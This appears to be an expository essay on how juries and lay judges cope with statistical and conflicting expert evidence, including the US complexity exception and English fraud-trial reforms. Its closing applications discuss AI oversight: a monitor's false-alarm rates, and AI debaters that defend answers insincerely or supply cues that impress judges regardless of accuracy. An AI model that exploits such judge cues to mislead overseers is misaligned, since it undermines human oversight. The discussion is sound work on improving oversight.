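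Jurors had the most difficulty with what the match implied about guilt. The defence expert estimated that 57 men in the area could have left the hairs. Her figures imply a local population of about 29,000 white men, so the match narrowed the pool of suspects by a factor of about 500. People can misread this in two opposite ways.

One mistake, which lawyers call the *prosecutor's fallacy*, is to reason that because fewer than 1% of men would match by chance, there is less than a 1% chance that the hairs came from someone else. This confuses the chance of a match if the defendant is innocent with the chance that he is innocent if he matches. Without other evidence, he would be one of 57 equally likely sources, and the chance that the hairs were someone else's would be 56 in 57, or about 98%.

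The opposite mistake is to ignore the match because 56 other men would match too. Kaye, Hans and colleagues call this the *relevance fallacy* in *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007). The match is useful because jurors can combine it with the other evidence, as one juror did by pointing out that the other matching men were not "57 males of six foot tall, 170 pounds with a scar".

In the questionnaires, 40% of jurors agreed that the match was worthless. Nearly half agreed that the DNA showed about a 1% chance that someone else had committed the crime, but some could have reached that figure validly by combining the match with other evidence. Kaye and colleagues tried to separate these jurors from those who had committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Among jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of people, 55% gave the 1% answer, compared with 39% of those who rejected the 99% figure.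 The difference of 16 percentage points is a rough estimate of how many committed the fallacy.

The more common mistake was to treat the match as irrelevant, as the defence lawyer in the film had told the jury to do. The researchers kept the prosecution from suggesting the opposite fallacy. Earlier experiments had found the relevance fallacy in only 7% to 17% of participants. Their designs differed too much for a firm comparison, but the lawyer's argument may well have misled some jurors.

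There is no sign that deliberation corrected the jurors' fallacy. The share who rejected the claim that the match was worthless stayed at 51% after deliberation, and the share who rejected the 1% claim fell from 43% to 32%, according to Dann and colleagues. Some jurors may have changed their answer on the 1% claim because other evidence had persuaded them that the defendant was guilty.

Some answers that a researcher could mark wrong came from sensible doubts. Nearly a third of jurors did not accept that the DNA evidence excluded at least 99% of the population, although both experts' figures implied it. In deliberation, several questioned the FBI's database of about 5,000 men. One asked whether it represented the local population, a criticism the defence expert had also made.

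Earlier experiments suggest that people usually give DNA statistics too little weight compared with Bayes's rule, a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a juror thinks the odds are 2 to 1 that a bloodstain is the defendant's, and then learns that his DNA matches and that 2 in 100 people would match by chance. A match is 50 times as likely if the blood is his, so the odds should rise to 100 to 1, but most people report lower odds. Kaye and colleagues caution that several of these experiments used only students, and that the participants read short summaries instead of watching a trial.

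The wording of a statistic also changes how people respond to it. In research that Hans reviews, people found a probability of 0.001 more impressive than "1 in 1,000", and people with weak number skills were less likely to see that 10% and "10 out of 100" are the same. In one experiment, 22% of participants committed the prosecutor's fallacy after hearing that an innocent defendant's hair had a 2% chance of matching. Only 5% committed it when they heard instead that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Restating a probability as a number of people is an easy way to help, though the 40% who dismissed the match in the mock trial had also heard such numbers.

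### Notes, questions, notebooks and tutorials

Dann and colleagues also used the DNA trial to test several aids, giving each combination to ten juries. One aid was a checklist that took jurors through the DNA dispute step by step. Another was a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and a copy of the checklist.

| Aids allowed | Average score after deliberation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.77 |
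| Notes | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions to experts | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 6.00 |
| All of these | 6.14 |

No group scored significantly higher than the juries without aids. The juries with a checklist, a notebook or all the aids did beat those with notes alone, but the notes-only juries had the lowest average of all. Those comparisons support Hans's summary that notebooks and checklists improved performance, but the most basic one, with unaided juries, does not.

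Jurors liked the aids much more than these scores justify. For example, 85% of those who could take notes called the opportunity helpful. Asking lay judges whether an aid helped them is therefore a poor way to test it. Of the 20 juries that had the checklist, only two tried to work through its questions together, and both gave up about halfway. A court that wants jurors to answer every question has to require them to, as some verdict forms do.

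Of the 160 jurors who could question the experts, 35 did. They often asked about real weaknesses, and ten of their 49 questions concerned the FBI's database. But the jurors who asked had taken more mathematics and science courses than those who did not, so letting lay judges ask questions may help least when they understand little of the evidence. Among jurors who explained why they had asked nothing, 77% saw no need and 8% said they had not understood enough to ask.

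Tutorials could supply the missing background. Hans cites a few studies in which training helped people understand statistics and scientific causation. She also describes a video about the patent system made by the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. A small study found that it greatly increased viewers' knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that it favoured the patent office's point of view. This objection would be much more serious if an AI system wrote the tutorial for the person judging its claims. Hans also favours letting jurors discuss the evidence during the trial, though she gives no separate result for its effect on comprehension.

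### Too much evidence or too hard an idea

A case can be difficult because it contains a lot of evidence or because it depends on an idea that is hard to grasp. Notes mainly help with the first problem. About two-thirds of the jurors who took notes said the notes helped them remember the evidence, but fewer than one in five said the notes helped them understand it. Jurors in the experiment watched a 70-minute film, so they had little to remember. Dann and colleagues estimate that a real trial of this kind would take two to four days, so notes could be more useful in court.

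Jurors' difficulty with the law is a separate problem. *Psychological issues in the civil trial* (Greene, 2021) lists trouble with instructions, alongside complexity, as an obstacle to sound decisions. In the DNA experiment, 25 of the 28 questions that juries sent to the judge while deliberating were about the law. Most were requests for further explanation of "reasonable doubt".

Deliberation probably helps jurors remember details more than it helps them understand difficult ideas. If only one of eight jurors remembers a detail, she can tell the others, and they will often recognise it. If she is the only one who sees why the prosecutor's fallacy is wrong, she has to persuade the other seven, who may find the fallacy more natural than her explanation.

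The case for juries is that lay people seldom need to master a whole subject. Jury verdicts follow the strength of the evidence, juries agree with judges as often in complex trials as in simple ones, and most of the complex verdicts that Lempert examined were defensible. The case against juries is that they can agree with judges because both made the same mistake, and that in the one experiment where the correct answers were known, large minorities made errors that deliberation did not correct. These positions are compatible if most technical cases depend mainly on questions that lay people can handle, but they conflict when a verdict depends on a single inference that many people get wrong.

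Overseers of AI systems will face both kinds of difficulty. A 2,000-page test log is difficult mostly because it is long, and several lay people could divide it among themselves. But suppose one in 10,000 of an AI agent's actions is harmful, and an automated monitor catches every harmful action but also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, yet an overseer might conclude from the 1% figure that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. Adding more overseers would not fix this if many of them made the same mistake, but someone who understands statistics could fix it by giving them the number of real and false alarms instead of the percentage.

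## How lay people choose between experts who disagree

The two experts in the DNA experiment disagreed about how many local men could have left the hairs, and the jurors knew only as much of the science as the experts and lawyers had told them. Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, argued in 1901 that courts give a jury in this position a task it cannot perform.

### Hand's argument and his tribunal

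Hand's argument runs as follows:

1. A court hears experts because the jurors lack the knowledge to decide some question themselves.
2. When the experts contradict each other, the jurors have to decide which of them is right.
3. Deciding that on the merits takes the knowledge that the jurors lack.
4. So the jurors cannot choose between the experts on the merits.

Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and thinks relying on the witnesses' credibility is "more of an illusion than a solution". He adds that the trial judge, as gatekeeper, has the same difficulty.

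The third premise is too broad. Jurors can settle some disagreements by checking a statement against its source, and experts can teach them enough to follow part of a dispute. But the premise holds when the disagreement depends on a statement only a specialist can assess, such as whether a lung disease gets worse in everyone who has it.

Hand proposed that "a board of experts or a single expert, not called by either side", should advise the jury on the general propositions of the subject, instead of the parties' witnesses (quoted in Dillon, 2018, *Expertise on Trial*). The jurors would still decide the facts of the particular case. In the asbestos trial that Lempert reviewed, such a board could have explained that asbestosis varies from patient to patient, and the jurors could then have decided how ill each plaintiff was likely to become.

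Hand thought it was a historical accident that experts testified as ordinary witnesses, since courts had once chosen jurors who knew the subject or asked skilled people for advice. Ten years later, as a judge in a patent case, he still complained that courts "blunder along" without impartial scientific help.

Someone has to choose the members of a neutral board, and if the members are wrong, no opposing expert is there to say so. Jurors may also listen less carefully to neutral experts. Dillon cites an experiment in which jurors paid more attention to experts the opposing sides presented than to one the court appointed.

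### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between experts without a tribunal. He accepts that a novice usually cannot assess an expert's reasons, but argues that she may still have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments and rebuttals, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other specialists' assessments, interests and biases, and past track records.

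A novice can learn something from an argument that she cannot fully follow. If one expert answers every point the other makes and the other answers none in return, this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even though the novice cannot tell whether the answers are correct. Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies, which might mean that an expert has thought about the objections before. He calls this sign much weaker, because a good debater or a well-coached witness can reply smoothly without knowing the subject. Rebuttals are harder to fake than fluency only if the other side can tell the novice when a rebuttal is empty.

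Agreement among experts is useful only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose an expert X endorses a claim. The strength of this evidence is the chance that X would endorse the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that X would endorse it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, then agrees, the combined strength is

[P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

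The second fraction compares how often Y agrees with X when X is right and when X is wrong. For example, if X endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, the first fraction is 2, and a novice who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1 when X endorses a claim. If Y is equally accurate and forms her opinion independently, her agreement raises the odds to 4 to 1. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second fraction is 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

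Y's agreement can be worthless even if she does not follow X blindly. If she agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the second fraction is still 1. Her agreement helps only if she was more likely to reject X's mistakes than X's correct answers, perhaps because she ran her own experiment or looked for objections that X had missed.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He therefore rejects simply counting the experts on each side when a field is divided. The smaller group may be more reliable, and its members may have reached their opinions more independently.

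Credentials are partly another form of agreement among experts. A university awards a degree when its examiners think the student has mastered what they consider the subject's basic facts and methods. A novice can check that a degree is real, but if the whole field is wrong about something, its graduates will probably share the mistake. Credentials also help little when each side can hire a professor to support it.

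An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. The gap doesn't prove that the company-funded reports were wrong, since companies may prefer to fund research on drugs that already look promising. But if one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth and the novice knows nothing else about them, she should trust the other one. This often doesn't help in a lawsuit, where both experts usually have a paying client. A bias that everyone in a field shares is harder to notice, because comparing the experts doesn't reveal it.

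Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for choosing between experts. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were thousands of possible answers and the expert repeatedly chose the right one.

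An expert's track record is hard to fake if someone else keeps it, though an expert who keeps her own can leave out the failures. The main weakness of relying on track records is that novices often can't get them. Goldman concedes that a juror has no opportunity to investigate the witnesses' past answers.

### Brewer's objection

Scott Brewer, a legal scholar, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a few years earlier. As Dillon recounts, he examined four methods that a juror or judge might use. They could second-guess the expert directly, but that requires knowledge they lack. They could look for failures of general logic, such as self-contradiction, but few expert errors are that obvious. They could also go by demeanour, which has no particular connection to being right, or by credentials, which are often about equal. Brewer concluded that when two sincere experts have roughly equal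 credentials, a non-expert's choice between them will on average be no better than chance.

Brewer's objection is about justification as well as accuracy. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red, nobody would accept the verdict, even if it happened to be right. Brewer thinks a verdict is just as unacceptable when it depends on which scientist impressed the jurors more. He therefore wanted one person to have both the legal authority to decide and enough scientific training to understand the evidence.

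Brewer and Goldman disagree less than they first appear to. Brewer accepts that credentials can be a rational guide when they are clearly unequal, and Goldman accepts that many novices will have no good evidence for choosing between experts. Goldman has most confidence in track records, which are not among Brewer's four methods. A juror who could see that one expert had been right far more often on similar questions would have a justified reason to prefer that expert, and would choose correctly more often than by chance. Without such a record, how well jurors choose depends largely on which cues they use.

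### When credentials swayed mock jurors

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a fictional trial. The plaintiff claimed that exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Across versions of the video, his expert had either prestigious degrees and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles. The expert also spoke either in jargon or in plain language, referring to "hepatomegaly" in one case and liver disease in the other. Graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the jargon and plain-language testimony gave the same information. The defence's expert always had prestigious credentials and used jargon.

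| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, prestigious credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, prestigious credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive to jurors when his testimony was hard to understand. When he spoke plainly, jurors tended to find him more persuasive with modest credentials, though that difference could easily be due to chance. With strong credentials, he was also more convincing when he used jargon than when he used plain language, which is worrying because his evidence was the same.

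The verdicts alone are weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues suggest. The two jargon groups had only 12 and 16 members, so the gap between 91% and 64% is roughly 11 out of 12 against 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report a one in a thousand probability of such a gap arising by chance, but with these counts it is about one in eleven. The jurors' estimates of causation support the finding better. The jurors did not deliberate or hear a cross-examination, and the case had no correct verdict, so the experiment does not show whether plain language made anyone more accurate.

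Jurors also differ in what persuades them. *Individual versus group decision making* describes earlier research in which the soundness of an expert's methods influenced people who enjoy thinking hard, while the expert's credibility influenced people who do not. Neil Vidmar and Shari Diamond defend jurors who consider credentials. According to Dillon, they point out that courts instruct jurors to do so.

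### Which flaws jurors notice

If lay judges could recognise a badly designed study, they would need credentials less. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports a test of this with 223 people eligible for jury service. They read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defence's expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility. Some read about a valid study. Others read about one with no control group for comparison, one with a *confound* (another difference between the groups that could explain the results), or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the participants.

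Only the missing control group lowered people's ratings of the evidence. McAuliff, Kovera and Núñez had found the same in an earlier, similar experiment, in which no flaw changed the verdicts. So lay people can notice some omissions, perhaps because the need for a comparison is fairly intuitive. To notice a confound, they have to think of another explanation for the result, which is easier for someone who knows what usually goes wrong in such studies.

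Trial judges may not screen out flawed studies before they reach a jury. Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes an experiment in which judges read about a psychologist's planned testimony in a workplace harassment case, with the same three kinds of flaw. According to Dillon, the flaws had no significant effect on whether the judges would admit the testimony.

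Even when people recognise good research, they may not use it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues gave fictional criminal cases to people with doctorates and to laypeople, about 90 in each of four groups. In each case, the defence relied on a study suggesting that a witness's memory could be wrong. Laypeople rated the research as more reliable when it had about 1,000 participants than when it had about ten (68 versus 53 out of 100 in one experiment). People with doctorates also trusted replications and *meta-analyses*, which pool many studies, more than single studies. Laypeople did not, although they had just read a glossary of these terms and passed a test on it.

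None of these features affected how guilty either group thought the suspect was, and people who trusted the research more were not clearly less inclined to think him guilty. Wiechert and colleagues caution that short written cases are very different from a real trial. Part of the result may also make sense, because someone who already believes that leading questions distort a child's memory doesn't need a large study to persuade her, and she still has to decide whether this child was wrong.

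### When experts cancel each other out

Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested whether an opposing expert could help jurors by pointing out flaws they would otherwise miss. In their first experiment, Dillon reports, an expert who criticised the other side's methods made mock jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony, however good the critic's own testimony was. In their second, they found limited evidence that the critic helped jurors distinguish sound research from unsound, and strong evidence of general scepticism.

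If jurors respond that way, the side with the weaker science gains by hiring a critic even without winning the scientific argument, because it benefits if jurors ignore both experts and decide on other evidence. General scepticism would also make a debate judge's stated probability harder to interpret, because a judge who ends at 50% may have noticed a real uncertainty or may have stopped believing anyone.

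Jurors can also give too little weight to the kind of evidence Goldman prefers. In death penalty cases, experts sometimes testify about how dangerous a defendant will be. An expert can offer a clinical opinion, based on personal judgment, or an actuarial estimate, based on statistics about what similar people went on to do. The actuarial estimate comes with something like a track record, but in research by Daniel Krauss and Bruce Sales that Dillon cites, mock jurors gave more weight to the clinical opinion.

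### Choosing between AI debaters

A lay judge has much less evidence for choosing between two copies of the same AI model than between two human experts. The copies have the same training, so they exactly meet Brewer's condition of equal credentials, which experts in court meet only approximately. If developers reward each copy for winning, the two also have the same interest. They may not meet his condition of sincerity, because one of them may be defending an answer that it would not have given by itself.

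Fluency doesn't help a lay judge decide which side is right either, because a current model can reply at once, in confident technical language, on either side of almost any question. The PCB experiment suggests that a judge who can't follow the language will rely on some other cue, and a debater that has learned what impresses judges can supply that cue. Requiring plain language would at least make it easier for judges to ask what a statement means.

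Asking more models has the problem that Goldman identified with followers and shared teachers. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, and some have learned from each other's output. But their independence is easier to measure than that of human experts. Researchers can take questions with known answers and count how often a second model agrees with the first when the first is wrong. If the second agrees with 95% of the first model's correct answers and 90% of its incorrect ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by only about 1.06, and a judge should give it almost no weight.

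A lay judge can still learn from rebuttals, but not by counting them. In Goldman's example the weaker expert fails to answer, whereas an AI debater can nearly always produce something that looks like an answer. The judge should give more weight to a rebuttal that points to something she can check, such as a line in a test log, than to one that only adds another technical assertion.

It is easier to compile a track record for an AI system than for an expert witness, because a developer can put thousands of past questions to a model and publish the results. Suppose two different models answer a yes-or-no question freely and disagree. On similar questions in the past, one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. If their errors are independent, the first model is right and the second wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The first model is therefore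 right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%. A judge with the full records does not have to assume independence, because she can count how often each model was right when they disagreed in the past.

When a researcher assigns sides to two copies of one model, each copy defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge cannot tell from the model's track record which copy is right in a given debate. Researchers can instead measure how often judges reach the right answer after such debates, which is a track record of the whole procedure, including the judge.

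A track record covers only questions whose answers someone eventually learned, and those may be easier than the ones that most need oversight. Goldman thought it reasonable to trust the students of a proven expert, because they had probably acquired similar knowledge and methods. That inference is weaker for a new version of an AI model, since further training can change its behaviour in ways its predecessor's record would not reveal. Developers can test the new version, but only on questions they already have the answers to. An overseer can compare a model's forecast of next week's hospital admissions with what happens, but she may have no comparable record to consult when she has to decide whether to believe its claim that a rare failure will not occur in the next ten years.

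## The complexity exception: taking whole cases away from lay judges

If jurors cannot tell which of two experts is right, a court could let a judge decide the case alone. American courts disagreed about this idea, known as the *complexity exception*, in the 1970s, when some business lawsuits grew so large that judges doubted any jury could follow them. England has debated a similar rule for fraud trials since the 1980s, and Parliament was considering one again in late 2026.

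### The Seventh Amendment and a footnote

In the United States the obstacle is the Seventh Amendment, which dates from 1791 and preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. England at that time had separate courts of law and equity. Courts of law used juries and mostly awarded damages. In courts of equity, a judge called the chancellor gave other remedies, such as ordering someone to stop doing something, and did not need a jury. Federal courts merged the two systems in 1938, but American judges still ask which kind of English court would have heard a similar dispute. If it would have been a court of law, either side can insist on a jury, even when the suit relies on a newer statute.

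In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), shareholders of an investment company sued its directors and brokers on the company's behalf. Such suits had belonged to equity, but the Court held that the shareholders could have a jury on any issue for which the company itself could have had one. It said the right depends on the nature of each issue rather than the character of the whole lawsuit. A footnote listed three factors for deciding whether an issue is legal: how courts handled such questions before the merger of law and equity, what remedy the plaintiff wants, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries".

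The Court did not explain the last item or use it to decide the case. *The Right to Trial by Jury in Complex Civil Litigation* points out the irony that judges soon relied on this footnote to deny jury trials, although the decision containing it had expanded the right to them.

### Boise Cascade, U.S. Financial and the Japanese televisions

Three lawsuits produced the main rulings.

| Case | Evidence | Expected length of trial | Ruling |
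|---|---|---|---|
| Boise Cascade (1976) | Over 900,000 documents | Four to six months | No jury |
| U.S. Financial (1979) | Over 100,000 pages for the jury to read | At least two years | Jury, with no exception for complexity |
| Japanese Electronic Products (1980) | Over 20 million documents and 100,000 pages of testimony taken before trial | About a year | No jury if the case is too complex to decide rationally |

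The figures for Boise Cascade and the Japanese case count what the lawyers had gathered, and a jury would have seen only part of it.

The plaintiffs in *In Re Boise Cascade Securities Litigation* (1976) were newspaper publishers who had exchanged their shares in a paper company for Boise shares worth about $75 each, which later fell to about $12. They claimed that Boise's accounts had hidden its troubles. Jurors would have had to compare Boise's accounts with the ones the publishers said it should have kept, covering more than five years and more than a billion dollars in assets and liabilities. Experts would have defended competing accounting methods, several of which might count as "generally accepted". Judge Morell Sharp of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington concluded that a jury "would not be a rational and capable fact finder", and he removed it.

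Some other trial judges followed him. One had presided over a five-month antitrust trial against IBM, in which the jury deadlocked after 19 days. When he asked the foreman whether juries should hear such cases, the foreman replied that a qualified jury would have to be "a computer technician, a lawyer, an economist".

U.S. Financial was a property company whose reported assets grew from under $340,000 in 1962 to more than $310 million in 1971, shortly before it collapsed. Investors brought about 20 lawsuits against the company, its insiders, its accountants and others. The trial judge removed the jury on his own initiative, although most of the plaintiffs and defendants wanted to keep it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restored the jury by two votes to one in *In re U. S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979). The dissenting judge predicted "judicial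 chaos", but the majority did not believe that any case was beyond a jury's abilities.

In *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Indus. Co.* (1979), two American companies accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring for about 30 years to ruin them by selling televisions too cheaply in the United States. The case involved 24 defendants and nearly 100 other alleged conspirators, and many of the documents were in Japanese. Edward Becker, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, refused to remove the jury.

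The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, disagreed with him, again by two votes to one. It held in *In Re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980) that a judge must deny a jury trial when jurors could not decide the case rationally, with a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law. The court meant this for exceptional cases. A judge must first consider whether splitting up the lawsuit or using special trial techniques would make it manageable for a jury, and must state in detail what makes the case too complex.

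The court left Becker to decide whether the television case met this standard. No jury heard the case because it was decided by summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for one side. *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1983) was one of the later appeals.

The Third Circuit's exception never became a national rule. The Supreme Court declined to review the U.S. Financial decision in 1980, and it does not appear to have settled the conflict since. In Granfinanciera v. Nordberg (1989), it suggested that the Ross footnote concerned whether Congress may assign a type of dispute to an agency or a specialised court. That leaves a judge little support for denying a jury merely because a case is hard. The argument continued, and *Juries in Complex Intellectual Property Cases* (1994) describes how it spread to patents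 and other technology. Two years later, in Markman, the Supreme Court gave judges one kind of patent question and left the rest of the case to the jury.

### What the chancellor would have done

Supporters of the exception tried to show that equity would have taken complex cases in 1791. Their best evidence was that the chancellor sometimes settled complicated accounts, for example between business partners, partly because a jury could not. The Third Circuit was not persuaded, because it knew of no case where he had done this for someone who only wanted damages for a wrong, as the American television makers did.

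Clench v. Tomley, a 1603 case, was about who owned a piece of land. The evidence went back sixty years and was mostly in old papers. The chancellor stopped the jury trial because his court could judge books and deeds better than "a jury of ploughmen".

Both sides commissioned historical research on these precedents. According to *Presenting Technical Material to a Jury*, lawyers for the American television makers hired Morris Arnold, who found no good historical basis for an exception. IBM, then facing its own long antitrust case, hired the English judge Lord Devlin, who reached the opposite conclusion.

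The appeals judges were now in much the same position as jurors hearing paid experts disagree. They admitted that they could not tell which side had read the records of the 1603 case correctly, because they had not seen them. But they were able to conclude that even if the chancellor had acted because the case was complex, one obscure decision that no later equity court seemed to have cited was too little to establish a rule.

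Devlin argued, more ambitiously, that the chancellor of 1791 would have taken a lawsuit too complex for a jury, because he had some freedom to decide which cases he took and knew that juries had limits. The Third Circuit declined to base a constitutional right on a prediction about an eighteenth-century official. It reasoned that if lawsuits had changed so much that juries could no longer decide some of them fairly, courts should base that conclusion on present conditions.

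### Is a verdict fair if the jury did not understand the case?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's property without "due process of law", which includes a fair hearing. The Third Circuit argued that a fair hearing should keep the risk of error low and produce a decision based on the evidence and the law, which jurors cannot do if they understand neither. The court considered losing the jury less serious than losing a fair hearing, because courts of equity and admiralty have always given people fair trials without a jury. It concluded that the right to a jury should give way when the two rights conflict. *A Rationale for an Exception to the Seventh Amendment Right* (Loo, 1981) also defends an exception on due process grounds.

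The Ninth Circuit was willing to assume that people have a right to a competent decision-maker, but it denied that juries fall short. A case that looks impossible at the start usually looks simpler by trial, because the lawyers have to turn it into a coherent story for whoever is listening. The judge can also hold separate trials on some issues, let the parties summarise bulky records, or appoint a *special master*, an outsider who might sort out the accounts and report to the jury.

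The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about the factual question of whether juries can understand very complex cases with this kind of help, and neither had much evidence. Later research found that juries agree with judges about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. This gives the Ninth Circuit some support, but most of the trials studied were far smaller than these.

Judges can overturn a verdict that the evidence could not reasonably support. The Ninth Circuit found this safeguard against irrational verdicts reassuring, but the Third Circuit replied that it only rules out the worst ones. If the evidence could reasonably support either side, a verdict from jurors who understood nothing and tossed a coin would always pass this test.

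### One judge or twelve jurors

Removing the jury makes sense only if the judge would do better. The Ninth Circuit wrote that "no one has yet demonstrated" that one judge finds facts better than a group of citizens, and judges generally know no more about computers or economics than jurors do. The Third Circuit conceded that it could not presume a judge to be more intelligent than a jury or more familiar with a technical subject.

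It relied on other advantages that judges have over jurors. A year-long trial is a judge's ordinary work, but it can disrupt a juror's career and family life. Judges have practice separating issues and weighing expert testimony. They have to explain their findings in writing, which makes it harder to skip a difficult issue, and they can reopen the trial if they realize while deliberating that they are confused. In the Boise Cascade decision, Sharp added that he could study the exhibits in depth, reread each day's testimony and question the witnesses himself.

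He also worried that a dispute about commercial accounts might go to jurors with little recent experience of business, because he expected to excuse people whose jobs would suffer from months of service. The expected length of a trial can therefore make a jury less able to decide the case by changing who serves on it.

Most of these advantages help more with a large quantity of evidence than with a difficult idea. A judge who misunderstands a statistic may still misunderstand it after rereading the transcript. Several of the advantages also come from the judge's tools rather than from being a judge. A court could give jurors daily transcripts or require written reasons from them, though it could not so easily free them for a year.

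The complexity exception therefore moves a technical case from a group of lay judges to one lay judge with more time, better tools and legal training, rather than to a specialist adjudicator. The Third Circuit acknowledged that a case might be too complex for the judge as well, and put off that problem until such a case appeared.

### Deciding what is too complex

Any exception needs a way to identify the cases it covers. The Third Circuit told trial judges to look at three factors:

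- the size of the lawsuit, as shown by the expected length of the trial, the amount of evidence and the number of issues;
- the difficulty of its ideas, as shown by the amount of expert testimony and the length of the legal instructions;
- how hard it would be to separate the issues from one another.

The Ninth Circuit had already doubted that any such test could work. It asked whether juries would lose nearly every tax case if complicated accounts were enough to remove them. Plane crash cases can depend on metallurgy and engineering, so it was not obvious why juries should keep those but lose accounting cases.

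The two sides in the television case gave very different estimates of its complexity. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recounts, the defendants argued that the jury might have to answer more than 15,000 questions about the conspiracy for each product market, because each defendant might have conspired with any of 108 others. The plaintiffs wanted to ask only whether each defendant had joined an unlawful conspiracy. Becker suspected the truth was somewhere in between. Each side had an obvious reason for its estimate, but a judge who must decide before the trial has little besides such estimates to rely on.

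The size of a case is also a poor guide to whether lay people will make mistakes. The mock trial about mitochondrial DNA would have fallen far short of the Third Circuit's standard, yet many of its jurors wrongly dismissed the DNA match. A fraud case with a million invoices might depend on whether a manager lied about them, which most jurors could probably decide.

John Gibbons, who dissented in the television case, thought that the courts had created much of the complexity. Modern procedure lets plaintiffs combine many claims against many defendants, and Becker had joined two such lawsuits into one trial. Gibbons argued that the Constitution guarantees a jury for each claim, but not the same jury for all of them, so the remedy was to separate the claims and give them to different juries. He could not imagine a single claim that a judge could understand but a jury could not. Separate trials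 would be slow and expensive, but he thought a constitutional right mattered much more than efficiency.

Separate juries have a drawback that Gibbons did not discuss. If the alleged conspiracy was visible only in a pattern across many companies, a jury that heard about one company might miss it.

### Juries as a check on officials

Gibbons also worried about how judges would use their new power. A judge who disliked antitrust suits, for instance, might find them too complex more often, perhaps without realising why. An appeals court could correct this in theory, but he suspected it would feel enormous pressure not to order a new trial if the first had lasted a year and had no other fault.

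He doubted that any court, with or without a jury, can be sure of finding the truth. But a court can follow a procedure that the public accepts. He described the jury as "a sort of ad hoc parliament" and thought people accept a judgment more readily when fellow citizens have taken part in it.

The Ninth Circuit recalled that British colonial administrators had avoided juries by moving cases into vice-admiralty courts, which had none, and that restrictions on jury trial were among the colonists' main grievances in the Declaration of Independence.

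The Third Circuit answered that jurors who do not understand a case are hardly a check on anyone, and that their confusion can itself make the court's power arbitrary. This is a fair reply about a particular verdict, but it does not answer Gibbons's concern about who decides that the jurors will be confused. A biased judge could claim that jurors would be confused by a case they would have understood.

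### England's proposals for fraud trials

England has no equivalent of the Seventh Amendment, so Parliament can remove juries by passing an ordinary law. Civil juries have almost disappeared there. The Ninth Circuit attributed their decline mainly to manpower shortages during the First World War and cost-cutting during the Depression, rather than to doubts about jurors' abilities. The remaining dispute is about criminal trials, especially for fraud.

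In 1986 a government committee under Lord Roskill proposed that a judge and two people with business experience should try complex frauds in place of a jury. The government did not adopt the idea. Section 43 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 would have let a judge try a serious fraud alone if the trial's length or complexity would place too great a burden on jurors. Unlike Roskill's plan, it would not have brought in people who knew the subject. The section needed further approval from Parliament to take effect, but Parliament never gave it and repealed the section in 2012.

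Sir Brian Leveson's 2025 review of the criminal courts revived the idea. The government's Courts and Tribunals Bill followed his recommendations, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), a summary of the first main debate on it. The bill would have created a division of the Crown Court in which judges sat alone, and it included separate provisions for complex fraud. After strong opposition from lawyers, reported in Scottish Legal News' *England*, the government dropped the broader plan in October 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) announced that the government was keeping the provisions for "technical and lengthy" fraud and financial offences.

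These provisions were not yet law in late 2026. UK Parliament records show that the House of Commons considered the amended bill on 13 October and that the bill had reached the House of Lords by 22 October. In mid-November, *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?* (Belton, 2026) still described judge-alone fraud trials as a proposal.

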